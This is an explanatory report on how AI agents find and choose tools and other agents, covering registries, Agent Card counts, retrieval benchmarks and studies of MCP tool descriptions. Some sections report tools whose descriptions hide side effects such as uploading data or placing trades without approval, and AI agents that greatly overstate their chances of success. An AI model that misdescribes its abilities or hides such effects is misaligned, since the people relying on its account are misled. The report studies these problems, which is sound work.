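In Smith's Contract Net Protocol of 1980, a program with a task finds providers by broadcasting an announcement instead of searching a directory. The announcement describes the task, says who is eligible, specifies what a bid must contain and sets a deadline. Programs with spare capacity compare the announcements they have received and bid on the ones that suit them. The program with the task, called the manager, chooses a bid and awards the contract. Because providers bid when the work is needed, their bids can reflect the specific task and their current workload, which a stored description can't.

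This works well on a network where an announcement reaches everyone. On the open internet, the planner would have to know which agents to send it to, which is the discovery problem again. It would also have to reveal something about a confidential contract to every potential bidder. The bids are also still only the bidders' own claims.

The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body founded in 1996, used a yellow-pages directory called the directory facilitator. Agents registered their services with it, and other agents searched the entries. A facilitator could pass a search on to other facilitators, up to a depth that the caller set, much as an ARD registry does in automatic mode. FIPA warned in its specification that the facilitator could not guarantee that the registered information was accurate.

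UDDI (Universal Description, Discovery and Integration) is the closest precedent for a public registry of services on the internet. IBM, Microsoft and SAP ran copies of a shared public directory, the UDDI Business Registry, where any company could list its web services. They stopped accepting entries in January 2006, after about five years.

Microsoft, IBM and SAP said they closed the UDDI Business Registry because it had served its purpose. Their official answers, in OASIS's *UDDI Business Registry Shutdown and Transition*, describe it as a way to prove that different vendors' UDDI software worked together. It held over 50,000 entries by the end. IBM also called it a proof of concept and an asset for testing, according to Computerwoche's *Microsoft, IBM, SAP discontinue UDDI registry effort*. UDDI's timeline, *Milestones* (2006), connects the closure to a shift towards use inside companies,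 for which UDDI software remained on sale.

This explanation is probably true but incomplete. The companies did continue to support the standard in their products, but if businesses had relied on the directory to find one another, someone would have had a reason to keep it running even after a successful test. A more candid blog post on Microsoft's site, *Shutdown of UDDI Public Registry* (2005), describes the closure as something like a tragedy of the commons. It says that nobody funded the registry directly, so nobody checked the entries or removed dead ones, and that much of the data was poor because anyone could publish. This is one insider's impression, but it accounts for the lack of users, which the official answers leave out.

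Today's systems have partly solved the problem of dead entries. In UDDI, a company submitted a record and then had to remember to update it, whereas registries that crawl files on the provider's own domain can fetch them again. According to *One Missing Field Keeps 53 Agent Cards Out of the Registry* (2026), APIs.io does this every night for Agent Cards and marks an agent's registration dead after three failed checks in a row.

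There are still no quality checks. An agent can register itself with APIs.io without an account or a key if it serves a card in the right format from a host it controls. This requirement keeps out some spam, but an operator who exaggerates what an agent can do can meet it in minutes.

Funding is also uncertain. Large companies with an interest in the standard run some of the main ARD services, as they did with UDDI, and they could likewise stop once they decide that the demonstration has served its purpose. The blogger guessed in 2005 that future public registries would charge fees and guarantee the quality of their listings. Private registries such as Google's seem a more likely successor, because the company that pays for one also benefits from keeping it accurate. The planner would then have a good list of vetted providers but would struggle to find any others.

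Demand is the biggest difference from 2006, since an agent may need a new provider in the middle of a job.

### How many Agent Cards are there?

Microsoft puts the number of tools that agents could use in the hundreds of thousands, but without saying how it counted. Agent Cards are easier to count because they sit at a known path. For his July count, Lane took every web host in the APIs.io catalogue, including company sites, documentation, developer portals and MCP servers. That gave 22,341 hosts, of which 20,185 answered. The later figures come from the same catalogue as it grew, with the last row taken from *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy*:

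| APIs.io count, 2026 | Providers with a card | Conformant |
|---|---|---|
| July | 65 | 10 |
| 16 September | 226 | 160 |
| Later in September | 421 | 258 |

In November, Lane (2026), in *X Has A Docs Platform Agent Card. What Reddit And Meta Publish*, referred to 934 conformant cards.

More companies were clearly publishing cards, but these figures can't show how quickly. The total nearly doubled within September, which suggests that APIs.io was also finding cards it had missed before. The grading also changed. *One Missing Field* reports that 52 of the 226 grades had been wrong until that week, 46 of them too harsh. APIs.io had assigned the grades by hand while collecting the cards, and had marked some down for faults that weren't in its grading rules. It now computes every grade from the card. Part of the rise from 10 conformant cards to 160 therefore comes from corrected grades.

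The test for "conformant" is also limited. APIs.io checks that "capabilities" is an object, that "skills" is a list and that the card states a protocol version. Of the 56 cards that failed in mid-September, 53 lacked the version. But A2A 1.0 moved this field. Ghumare explains in *A2A v1.0 Builder's Guide Part 1* that the card now lists its transports instead of giving a single address. Each transport has its own protocol version, as in the summariser's card above. If the check looks for the version only at the top level, where version 0.3 had it, the summariser's card would fail even though it follows the current specification.

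The catalogue's own text strengthens this suspicion. It describes "supportedInterfaces" as a departure from the specification's "additionalInterfaces", but the current specification uses "supportedInterfaces". It also classes many cards as conformant to version 1.0 even though they declare version 0.3. In October, A2A's command-line tool rejected APIs.io's own card (*The A2A CLI turns any script into an agent, and refused our own card*, 2026). The 258 and the 934 are best read as counts of cards that pass a few basic format checks, and an up-to-date A2A client might not be able to use them.

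A scan of 36.1 million domains found only 310 cards, or about one for every 116,000 domains. The rate in the APIs.io figures is much higher: Lane's July count found a card for roughly one host in 340. Most of the gap comes from which sites each count covered. APIs.io covers companies that already sell or offer services to other people's software, and these are the most likely to publish a card. Most domains belong to shops, blogs, clubs and the like, which have no agent to describe.

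But selection can't explain why the far larger scan found fewer cards in total. That scan must have missed cards that APIs.io found, run before companies published them, or applied a stricter test. APIs.io requests the card from documentation sites and developer portals as well as from a company's main address, so a scan that tried only main addresses would miss any card at an address such as docs.example.com. The larger scan indicates how rarely an arbitrary domain has a card at the place it checked, and the figure of 934 is closer to a minimum for the number of cards in existence.

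Many cards are on documentation sites because the companies that host the documentation generate them. In November, Lane published a series that compared companies that have cards with their competitors. Lane (2026) writes in *OpenSea Ships An A2A Card That Points At Real Work* that most of the companies he had looked at had a card from their documentation host with one generic skill. *Scale AI And Labelbox Both Publish Docs A2A Cards* (Lane, 2026) gives two examples from data labelling, *Replit And Lovable Publish Docs A2A Cards* adds two from software development, and *Criteo Publishes A Docs Generated A2A Card* adds one from advertising. Lane picked these companies himself, so the series doesn't show what share of all 934 cards is of this type.

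Cards from documentation hosts make a count of Agent Cards a less reliable measure of how many companies are ready for agents. In July, Lane argued that a card was one of the few signs of readiness that nobody could fake, because only the provider could put it there. But if a documentation host turns the feature on for all its customers, hundreds of companies can get valid cards without building an agent or even knowing that they have a card.

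Even a card that a company wrote itself may not lead to an A2A agent. Lane found that some of the ten cards that passed in July pointed to MCP servers, including those of the software company Pydantic and of Phish.in, an archive of live recordings by the band Phish. He concluded that companies wanted a standard place to tell agents what they offer and were using the card for that, whether or not they used A2A. A planner can still use such a card if its software also supports MCP. But a planner that needs 500 images labelled may find a valid but generic card from a documentation host on Scale AI's domain, and still not learn whether any agent there will take the job.

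## How does an agent choose among thousands of candidates?

The simplest method is to put every description in the model's context and ask it to pick one. This works for a handful of tools. But Microsoft's *Tool search* describes every tool as "both a capability and a distraction", and the descriptions take up space on every turn, even when the agent doesn't need them.

Maldonado Cárdenas, Astudillo and da Fonseca (2026), in *SSR*, tested how the number of candidates affects selection. For each of 200 search queries, GPT-4o mini, a small, older model, had to pick a relevant candidate from either the whole catalogue or a shortlist of at most 20 produced by keyword search. The candidates were ordinary text passages used in place of Agent Cards.

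| Candidates | Whole catalogue: tokens | Correct | Shortlist: tokens | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8,154 | 100% | 444 | 98% |
| 500 | 40,705 | 99% | 1,078 | 96% |
| 1,000 | 81,368 | 95.5% | 1,318 | 97% |
| 5,000 | 447,761 (estimate) | 0% | 1,561 | 89.5% |

With 5,000 candidates, every call that included the whole catalogue failed, because the prompt was more than three times as long as the model accepts. Newer models accept longer prompts, but catalogues can exceed their limits too. Arcade, a company that runs tools for other companies' agents, had 8,252 public tools in September 2026. Their definitions come to about 1.76 million tokens, more than any model tested in *Tool Recommendation for Multi-Step Agents* (Partee, Stevens and colleagues, 2026) could accept.

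Cost becomes a problem long before that. With 1,000 candidates, giving the model the whole catalogue cost about 60 times as much per choice as giving it a shortlist, and took six times as long. Accuracy is a weaker reason to use a shortlist. The model did slightly better with the whole catalogue at 100 and 500 candidates, because a shortlist sometimes leaves out every relevant candidate. At 1,000, the two methods differed by only three queries.

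### Retrieval and reranking

Large catalogues usually need a two-stage search. Retrieval quickly cuts thousands of descriptions to a shortlist, and reranking then puts the shortlist in a better order.

Retrieval by keywords scores a description by the words it shares with the request, with more weight for rare words. Maldonado Cárdenas and colleagues give each word or two-word phrase the weight

log((N + 1) / (n + 1)) + 1,

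where N is the number of cards and n is the number that contain it. If 3 of 1,000 cards contain "indemnification" and 200 contain "contract", the weights are about 6.5 and 2.6. BM25, the standard keyword formula, also considers how often a word occurs in a description and how long the description is. An index of which cards contain which words saves the software from scoring the rest. On 8.8 million passages, the index cut the time for a search from 70 seconds to under one without changing the results.

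Keyword search won't connect "hold harmless" with "indemnify", but retrieval by embeddings can. The usual measure of how close two of these lists of numbers are is cosine similarity. For a request q and a description d, it is

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|).

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the denominator is the product of the lengths of the two arrows that the lists represent. The result is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but this example uses two. If the request is (1, 2), a card at (2, 4) scores 1, a card at (2, 1) scores 0.8 and a card at (−2, 1) scores 0.

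A high cosine similarity doesn't guarantee a good match. In *Plan or Retrieve First?*, Zhang, Surana and colleagues (2026) had a language model write short descriptions of imagined tools, then used them to search 46,984 API functions. On requests for a single tool, the correct matches had a cosine similarity of 0.874 and the incorrect ones 0.872.

A reranker processes the request and one description together, so it can detect that a card covers termination clauses but not indemnification. This is slower than comparing embeddings, because a registry can compute each card's embedding before anyone searches, while a reranker has to process every pair during the search. Reranking is therefore practical only for a shortlist. Arcade retrieves candidates with BM25 and embeddings, then reranks the top ones. Its ranking service typically responds in 131 milliseconds, about half of which is spent on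 reranking.

A reranker can't recover an agent that retrieval missed, and both stages still depend on descriptions that providers may have worded to rank higher.

### Scoring a ranking

Researchers often score a ranking by its normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG). Each good result adds points, and it adds fewer the further down the list it appears. Dividing the total by the total for the best possible order gives a score between 0 and 1, often multiplied by 100. NDCG@5 counts only the first five results.

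The usual credit for a good result at position i is 1/log<sub>2</sub>(i + 1). Here is a search that returns five summarisers, three of which can do the planner's task:

| Position | Can do the task? | Credit available | Credit earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 3 | Yes | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | No | 0.43 | 0 |
| 5 | Yes | 0.39 | 0.39 |

The ranking scores 1.52. If those three are the only capable agents in the registry, the best order puts them first and scores 2.13, so the NDCG@5 is 0.71. But the NDCG@1 is 0, and a planner that calls the first agent gets a bad summary.

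### AgentSearchBench

*AgentSearchBench* (Wu, Mammadli and colleagues, 2026) judges search results by running the agents, whereas other search tests may count a result as correct because its description fits the request. Its 9,759 real agents come from OpenAI's GPT Store, Google Cloud Marketplace and the platform Agent.ai, and software could call 7,867 of them.

GPT-5.2 wrote 2,952 task queries based on the agents' documentation, such as a request for a mind map of a particular article in *Nature*. Five hundred of these queries combine several subtasks that may need different agents. The benchmark also has 259 high-level task descriptions, such as "Monitor, summarize, and compare news and web sources", each linked to about ten queries.

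The experiment took 66,740 runs. A language model graded each answer from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counted as success. An agent's relevance to a high-level description depended on how many of the linked queries it completed. Three human annotators checked 500 runs and agreed with the model's verdict in about 97% of cases.

ToolRet, a retriever trained on tool descriptions, scores highest on queries, with 37.5 on the retrieval measure that Wu and colleagues label NDCG@5. BGE, a general-purpose embedding model, scores highest on descriptions, with 23.1 on the same measure.

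These scores are probably NDCG@1, mislabeled as NDCG@5. They equal precision, the share of results that are relevant, for every method, which is expected when only the first result counts but very unlikely with five. The recall figures also fit cutoffs of 1, 5 and 20 rather than the stated 5, 10 and 20. If the labels are wrong, the best NDCG@5 is 31.7 on queries and 20.1 on descriptions, and the agent that ToolRet ranked first was relevant a little over a third of the time.

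Wu and colleagues conclude that the similarity between a request and an agent's description poorly predicts the agent's performance. The low scores support this, but they may partly result from how the benchmark was built. Running every callable agent on every query would have taken 23 million runs, so for each query they ran only the 20 agents that a combination of BM25, BGE and ToolRet ranked highest. Most other agents therefore count as irrelevant without being tested, and a retriever gets no credit for finding a good one among them.

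This may favour the three methods used to choose the agents. They came first, third and fourth of 13 on queries, though Tool-Embed, which was not used to choose them, came second. It may also exaggerate the difficulty of high-level descriptions, because the team chose which agents to run using the concrete queries, while the retrievers received only the broad description.

The generated queries probably favor keyword search too, since GPT-5.2 wrote them from the documentation and may have reused its words. Wu and colleagues also tried 200 questions from two existing benchmarks, one of expert exam questions and one of financial research. BM25's NDCG@5 fell from 26.7 on the generated queries to 2.2 on the exam questions and 4.7 on the financial ones, while ToolRet's fell from 31.7 to 19.4 and 14.7. They point out that the catalogue might contain no suitable agent for some of the benchmark questions,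 which would lower every method's score but doesn't explain why BM25's fell so much further.

The relevance labels are also noisy. Running twenty agents on each of 2,952 queries already takes 59,040 runs, so most agents can have had only one try at a query. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents are inconsistent across repeated runs, so some labels must reflect luck. Agents got reduced credit for succeeding at tasks outside their documentation, which makes the labels agree better with the descriptions and may hide part of the gap between descriptions and performance.

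The ranking of methods also depends on what the index contains. When the team added usage examples and other documentation, BGE's score for the first result rose from 31.8 to about 37, while ToolRet's fell from 37.5 to about 31. The benchmark therefore supports the claim that description search often picks the wrong agent more strongly than the claim that any one retriever is best.

For reranking, each method ordered the 20 agents that had performed best on the task. On queries, the best reranker reached an NDCG@1 of 66.7, against 51.4 for random order. On descriptions, GPT-5.2 scored 66.0, against 53.0 for random order. Random order does this well because the pool contains the strongest agents known for each task. A real shortlist would contain more agents that fail, and the experiment doesn't measure how well rerankers would spot them.

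Reranking helped much less with completeness, the share of tasks for which the top results include a capable agent for every subtask. Random order met this standard in the top five results for 61% of queries, and only one of the eleven rerankers did better, at 62.5%. A reranker may fill the top results with similar agents that all suit the most prominent subtask.

Wu and colleagues then tried probing, which means running the candidates on small trial tasks before ranking them. A language model wrote the trial tasks, and the candidates' answers became extra evidence for the reranker. The abstract says that this can "substantially improve ranking quality". On 100 high-level descriptions, the changes in NDCG@5 were small:

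| Reranker | Without probing | With probing | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGE Reranker v2 | 57.9 | 58.2 | +0.4% |
| Tool-Rank 8B | 60.8 | 61.7 | +1.5% |
| Qwen Reranker 4B | 61.0 | 61.9 | +1.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.3 | 59.6 | −2.7% |

Three rerankers gained less than one point each, and the one with the highest initial score lost more than one point. "Substantially" is too strong for these results. Probing might help more with a shortlist of mixed quality, since trial answers were most useful when they differed between agents. But this experiment doesn't test that, or how well a carefully designed challenge task would work.

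### Training a retriever on capabilities

Most retrievers are trained on general text, such as web searches and the passages that answer them. *Adapting Embedding Models for Agent Capability Retrieval* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) further trained three of them on AgentSelect, a collection of user requests paired with suitable capability profiles. A profile is a short text based on an agent's public description, including its tools and underlying model where known. Training moved the embedding of each request closer to that of its matching profile and away from others, while adjusting only about 0.1% of each model's parameters.

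They then tested the retrievers on two catalogues that were not in the training data. MuleRun is a marketplace for agents, and ClawHub is one for skills, which are packages of instructions and sometimes tools that an agent can load. The table gives the share of requests for which the correct entry came first:

| Retriever | MuleRun, before | After | ClawHub, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
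| BGE-base | 72.1% | 77.8% | 66.7% | 77.0% |
| EasyRec | 63.0% | 73.1% | 49.9% | 59.6% |
| KaLM-v1.5 | 50.1% | 64.1% | 45.3% | 56.1% |

All three improved on both catalogues, so the gains probably don't depend on one model's design. But these searches are easier than AgentSearchBench's. MuleRun has 59 agents in the test and ClawHub has 50 skills. Each request has exactly one correct entry, and GPT-5.4 wrote the ClawHub requests from the skills' own profiles. Chen and colleagues also used a tenth of each catalogue's requests to choose which version of the trained model to keep, so both catalogues had some influence on the model they tested.

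Most importantly, nobody ran the agents, so the training can teach a retriever that a request to "clear out the old promo stuff" calls for an email cleaner, but not which of two email cleaners deletes the wrong messages.

Comparing a request with every agent's full embedding takes more memory and time as the catalogue grows, so Guo and colleagues compress each embedding into a short code. For example, software could cut each agent's list of 768 numbers into eight pieces, group the agents' pieces at each position by similarity, and replace each piece with its group's number. Each agent's code would then be eight numbers long, and agents with similar abilities would tend to have similar codes.

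The team then trains a model to produce the right code directly from a request. A new agent gets a code from the existing groups if it fits them. Otherwise, the software refines the groups the new agent affects and leaves existing agents' codes alone. Later training also repeats examples of older agents so that the model can still produce their codes.

In a simulation with 4,000 agents, this method ranked the correct agent first 58% of the time, compared with 35% for BM25 and 36% for ordinary embedding search. That is a large advantage, but the first choice was still wrong in about two out of five cases, even though the simulation had fewer than half as many agents as AgentSearchBench. In the team's general comparison, the method's recall within the first five results was 0.76. Like the work on AgentSelect, the simulation measured whether the search returned the expected agent, not whether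 that agent then did the job.

### Search in deployed agents

Several companies now give an agent a search function instead of a full list of tools. Microsoft offers two functions, one that finds tools from a plain-language request and one that calls them. It recommends this approach when an agent has more than 10–15 tools. Anthropic and OpenAI also offer tool search, and PayPal uses it for over 2,000 tools. These systems search for tools, so their results may not carry over to a search for agents.

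An agent with a search function doesn't have to find everything at the start. *Skill-Venus* (2026) describes agents that write a new search request whenever a need arises, based on what has happened in the task so far. It also recommends judging the search by both the relevance of the results and how well the task turns out.

Many tasks need several tools, and one missing tool can make the whole task fail. If an agent must find a record and then edit it, it can't finish when the search returns only the editing tool. *Completeness and Cost of Retrieval Structures for Multi-Tool Requests in LLM Agents* (Zhang, 2026) measured this on 60 tasks in a simulated set of everyday apps. An agent received the 16 functions that a trained retriever ranked highest. It completed all 21 tasks for which those functions included everything required, but only 2 of the other 39. When given exactly the required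 functions, it completed 26 of those 39, so most of the failures came from the search rather than the difficulty of the tasks.

Complete sets of functions were hard to find. On 345 requests in the same apps, keyword and embedding searches found the full set in their first 16 results at most 6% of the time. The trained retriever reached 33% after learning from 90 example requests for the same functions. A language model that browsed the apps step by step reached 30% without any training, but it typically needed 31 model calls and about five minutes per request. It usually found the function the request named and stopped before finding the ones that supplied its inputs.

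Arcade's system returns five tool definitions for each task the agent describes. Partee and colleagues at Arcade tested its ranking on ToolRet, a public benchmark of 44,453 tools. The first ten results contained every required tool for 45% of queries, compared with 29% for BM25. In trials with the coding agent Codex on office work, the first search covered every required tool in 93% of sessions. The 93% and 45% figures are not comparable, because the Codex sessions searched only 100 tools rather than Arcade's full catalogue.

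The trials also compared search with giving the agent all 100 tools at once. Success rates were about the same. With search, the total bill was 5.5% lower for Codex, a difference small enough to be chance, and 21.8% lower for Claude Code, another coding agent. But in the Claude Code trials, the version with search also kept large tool results out of the conversation, so the whole saving can't be attributed to search alone. Each search adds a turn. Codex sessions with one search typically used 28% less input than those with the full list, while sessions with three searches used 32% more. Partee and colleagues estimate that a fixed list is cheaper for fewer than about 25 tools.

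The wording of the search also matters. Zhang and colleagues, at Apple, compared searching with the user's own words to having a model first imagine the tools it would need and then search for those. With five results, searching with the user's words found 37% of the required functions on single-tool requests, against 29% for searching with the imagined tools. For example, a request for the latest news about crime in Germany matched a tool called "German Police and Crime News Live", but a search for the model's imagined "news_article_search_api" missed it.

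On requests for several tools from one category, searching with the imagined tools found 19%, against 14% for searching with the user's words. Much of that advantage came from searching more widely, since searching with the user's words also found 19% when it returned ten results. But ten results give the model twice as many functions to read and choose from.

In both versions, at least 96% of the functions the model chose came from the search results. When the results contained none of the right functions, it chose wrong ones about 70% of the time instead of declining.

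## How often do descriptions match what the tool or agent does?

Search systems rank tools mostly by their descriptions, so a tool can rank highly even if its description is wrong. About one in eight MCP tool descriptions probably differs from the tool's code in a way that matters to a caller. That estimate comes from a study that compared thousands of descriptions with source code. Comparing descriptions with code is much less informative for agents, because an agent's code doesn't determine what the agent can do.

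### Comparing descriptions with code

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, call a tool inconsistent if its described function differs from its actual function, or if it has side effects that the description leaves out. In symbols, a tool is inconsistent if

F<sub>described</sub> ≠ F<sub>actual</sub> or E<sub>actual</sub> ⊈ E<sub>described</sub>,

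where F is what the tool does for its caller and E is the set of its effects on the surroundings, such as files it changes or data it sends elsewhere. The functions must match exactly, but the description may include side effects that never happen. If an author warns that a tool may overwrite files and it never does, the tool still passes.

The study distinguishes seven subtypes, which it illustrates with a tool that searches for files:

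| Subtype | Description | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| Overclaimed function | Search local and cloud files by name | Searches only local files |
| Undeclared function | Search local files by name | Also searches cloud storage |
| Misclaimed function | Search local files by name | Deletes the named file |
| Ambiguous function | Process local files | Searches local files by name |
| Heavy resource use | Search local files by name | Indexes the whole disk first |
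| Changed state | Search local files by name | Gives every user full access to the folder first |
| Data leakage | Search local files by name | Also uploads the query to a remote server |

These mismatches can all occur without bad intent. A programmer may write the description before finishing the feature, or add a feature later and forget to update the description.

Shi and colleagues built a detector that reads code without running it. Running the tools would give better evidence, but according to *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026), most published MCP servers don't start without extra work. The largest attempt to get around this used software agents to repair 64,611 collected servers, of which 37,288 could then run.

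For each tool, the detector collects the description, the function that handles calls, and the project's own functions that this handler uses, up to three levels deep. It also lists sensitive operations, such as making network requests and reading stored passwords. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, then compares the description with the code, using up to three prompts. It judges whether the two are consistent in response to the direct prompt, and whether they are inconsistent in response to the reverse prompt. If its answers differ, even only on the subtype, the model receives both explanations in an arbitration prompt and gives a final verdict.

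The results depend heavily on how the question is worded. On 400 tools the researchers labelled by hand, the direct prompt alone detected only 47% of the inconsistent ones. The reverse prompt alone detected all of them, but about a fifth of the tools it flagged were consistent. With all three prompts, 96% of the flagged tools were inconsistent.

### Results from 2,214 servers

The detector extracted 19,200 tools from 2,214 MCP servers written in Python. Of these tools, 2,170 (11.3%) had no description. One likely cause is that the Python library for MCP can copy a tool's description from the comment at the top of its function. If the programmer writes no comment, callers get a blank description.

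That left 17,030 tools to check, and the detector flagged 1,907 of them. This is 9.93% of all extracted tools, the figure Shi and colleagues emphasise, and 11.2% of the tools that had a description. The second percentage is the better measure of how often descriptions are wrong because it excludes tools without one.

Inconsistent tools appeared on 775 servers, or 35% of the total. Of these servers, 427 had only one inconsistent tool, while 183, about 8% of all servers, accounted for 60% of the cases. On servers with several cases, about two thirds of the inconsistent tools shared their server's most common subtype of inconsistency. A caller that finds a tool whose description overclaims therefore has some reason to doubt the other tools on that server.

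Overclaimed functions were the most common subtype, at 35.4% of all cases, or about 675 tools (4% of those checked). The four kinds of mismatched function together made up about three quarters of the cases, and undeclared side effects made up the rest. Shi and colleagues suggest that many tool authors describe capabilities they intended to build.

The study counts each of these cases as one inconsistent tool, but they vary widely in how much harm they could do. One tool's description offers local weather forecasts, but its code looks up exchange rates, which a caller would notice at once. A trading tool's description says the user must approve each order, but its code submits orders straight to the exchange. Another tool's description says it converts PDFs locally, but its code uploads them to an outside service. If the planner in the contract review used that converter, it would send a confidential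 contract to the outside service and still get back the text it wanted.

Existing scanners miss many of these problems. The hand-labelled sample contained 197 inconsistent tools. The security scanner Agent Scan flagged 50 of them, and Shi and colleagues' own version of MCPDiff, a method from an earlier study of 10,240 servers, flagged 90. MCPDiff mainly looks for behaviour that the description leaves out, so it is weak at detecting descriptions that overclaim.

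### How many did the detector miss?

Shi and colleagues report a recall of 97.5%: the detector flagged 192 of the 197 inconsistent tools in the hand-labelled sample. But half of that sample came from tools the detector had flagged and half from tools it hadn't, while among all the tools checked, unflagged ones outnumber flagged ones by about eight to one. The sample therefore gives far too little weight to unflagged tools, which include all the cases the detector missed.

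The study doesn't correct for this, but its counts are enough to do so. The calculation here applies the error rate in each half of the sample to all the tools with the same verdict:

| Detector's verdict | Tools | Inconsistent in the sample | Estimated inconsistent tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,907 | 192 of 200 (96%) | 1,831 |
| Not flagged | 15,123 | 5 of 200 (2.5%) | 378 |
| Total | 17,030 | | 2,209 |

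On these figures, the detector's recall is 1,831 / 2,209, or about 83%, and the true share of inconsistent tools is 2,209 / 17,030, or about 13%. So the detector is worse than reported, and inconsistent tools are somewhat more common.

Both numbers depend heavily on those five misses in a random sample of 200 unflagged tools. With a 95% confidence interval, the true share of unflagged tools that are inconsistent could be from about 0.8% to 5.7%. Recall could then be between 68% and 94%, and the overall share of inconsistent tools between 11.5% and 16%. Labelling another thousand unflagged tools would narrow these ranges considerably.

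Some of the missed cases are probably ambiguous descriptions. In a separate test on artificial examples, the detector caught only 26 of the 40 ambiguous cases, but at least 38 of the 40 cases of every other subtype. People would also disagree about some ambiguous cases, since there is no sharp line between a short description and an ambiguous one. Two of the study's authors labeled the hand-checked sample, and a third researcher settled disagreements.

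The 13% also applies only to servers written in Python, which make up nearly 40% of working MCP servers. Because nobody ran the tools, a tool whose code calls a service that has shut down would still count as consistent with its description.

### Incomplete and malformed metadata

In *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!*, Hasan, Li and colleagues (2026) report a much larger figure, with at least one problem in 97.1% of 856 tool descriptions from 103 MCP servers. They call these problems "smells", a programmers' term for signs of poor quality rather than outright errors.

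Three small language models scored each description from 1 to 5 on its purpose, usage guidelines, limitations, explanation of parameters, length and examples. An average score below 3 on any of these counted as a smell. By this standard, 89.8% of the descriptions failed to state the tool's limitations and 56% failed to state its purpose clearly. Official servers from companies such as PayPal and GitHub did no better than volunteers' servers.

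One low-scoring description reads, in full, "Creates PayPal Invoice Link." If the tool does create such a link, Shi and colleagues' detector should pass it. A detailed description with examples and limitations could score 5 on everything and still describe a cloud search that the code doesn't perform, because the scoring models never saw the code. The 97.1% is the share of descriptions that leave out something useful, and the 11.2% is the share that conflict with the code. The two problems overlap only where a description is so vague that nobody can tell what the tool does.

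The 97.1% figure also depends on a demanding standard. A description fails if it falls short on any one of six criteria. The guidance behind the scores recommends at least three or four sentences, though one accurate sentence may be enough for a simple tool.

Omissions can still hurt a caller. When the researchers asked a popular stock-price tool for Salesforce's price on a single day, it returned nothing, because the tool needs a start date and a later end date. An agent that got the empty result might conclude that there was no price for that day.

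To see how much such gaps matter, Hasan and colleagues had a model rewrite the descriptions of 202 tools, using records of real calls to add examples and limitations. On a benchmark of 231 tasks, the median gain in success rate across four models was 5.85 percentage points. For three of the models, the baseline came from another team's published results, so differences in set-up may explain part of the gain. For the fourth, Qwen3-Next, the researchers ran both versions themselves, and success rose from 15.6% to 21.2%.

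With better descriptions, however, three of the four models took many more steps to finish their tasks, and the success rate fell in 4 of the 24 combinations of model and subject area.

*From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) covers 18 categories of problem, including both accuracy and completeness. It reports that thousands of descriptions give a parameter the wrong meaning. It also reports that 73% of tool names are repeated, but this usually isn't an error, since MCP lets different servers use the same name.

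Software could automatically catch some simpler faults, such as an invalid web address, but often doesn't. When a client connects to an MCP server, it can send metadata about itself, including the addresses of its website and icon. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MCPGuard*, sent malformed versions of both addresses to 32 public servers from companies including Adobe, Google and Microsoft, and all 32 accepted them.

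The cause is in the official software libraries that most developers use to build servers. The MCP specification requires these fields to hold valid addresses, but the TypeScript library accepts any text, so servers built with it have the same gap. Sun and colleagues confirmed 19 such gaps in the TypeScript library and 13 in the Python one. Both libraries passed all 42 checks in MCP's official test suite, which detected none of these gaps.

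A malformed icon address poses little practical danger, and servers checked values more strictly when they had to act on them. Of the 21 servers that handled a request for a resource with a malformed identifier, 15 rejected it. The test covered what clients send, so it doesn't measure how many servers describe their own tools falsely. But it shows that a caller can't assume metadata has the right format, let alone that it is true, just because it passed through an official library.

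### What agents know about their own abilities

Suppose the operator of the clause summariser offers it as an MCP tool, and Shi and colleagues' detector examines it. The code sends the clause to a language model with an instruction to summarise it and name the parties, then returns the reply. The description lists the same steps, so the tool passes. But the model's summaries still mix up who indemnifies whom, and reading the code would not reveal that error.

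An operator who wants an accurate description could test the agent or, with less effort, ask the model how well it would do. The available evidence suggests the model's estimate would be too high.

The programming agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested were very overconfident when they reviewed finished work. The researchers also asked the agents to estimate their chance of success before starting, which is closer to what a capability description such as an Agent Card requires. The agents could read the code they would have to change, but could not edit or run anything. Gemini 3 Pro's estimates averaged 99%, but its true success rate was 22%.

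The agents were also poor at predicting which tasks they would fail. In comparisons between a task the agent solved and one it failed, Claude Opus 4.5 had given the solved task a higher estimated chance of success 64% of the time, GPT-5.2-Codex 62% and Gemini 53%. Guessing would give 50%. These figures are rough because there were only 100 tasks, and the confidence interval for GPT-5.2-Codex runs from 50% to 75%.

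Seeing the finished work didn't improve the models' predictions and may have made them worse, since all three models scored slightly lower afterwards. In one case, an agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Beforehand, the model put the chance of success at 45%, because the agent would have to know the exact name of an internal setting without being able to look it up. After seeing a plausible solution, the model raised its estimate to 82%, but the solution failed.

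Asking more than one model wouldn't have solved the problem either. Before the work began, all three models predicted the same outcome on 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

Average overconfidence is the easier part to fix. When Kaddour and colleagues adjusted GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence estimates for finished work to fit the known results, the average gap between stated confidence and actual success shrank from 0.42 to 0.01. But this adjustment requires results from real tasks, and an operator who has those can publish the success rate instead.

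Barkan tested whether models learn from failure when it costs them money. A model received nine offers of programming work, one after another, and could accept or decline each. It earned a dollar for each success and lost a dollar for each failure. Barkan chose the offers so that the model could do about half of them, so accepting everything would earn nothing on average. A provider in a Contract Net makes a similar decision whenever a task announcement arrives.

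GPT-4.1 kept accepting almost every offer and made roughly no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the offers and earned more, mainly because it became more cautious; it was no better than before at telling which tasks it could do. All the models, including Claude Sonnet 3.5, still predicted success more than half the time despite being shown a record of failures. They accepted about the right offers given the odds of success they estimated, but those estimates were wrong.

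These models date from 2024 and 2025, and Rabanser and colleagues found that later ones are better calibrated. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) tested untrained agents running on small models on household tasks in a text-based simulation, using the comparison of successes and failures described above. When the successes and failures came from different tasks, confidence in the first few steps was higher for the success about 83% of the time. When they were repeated attempts at the same task, confidence at the first step did no better than guessing.

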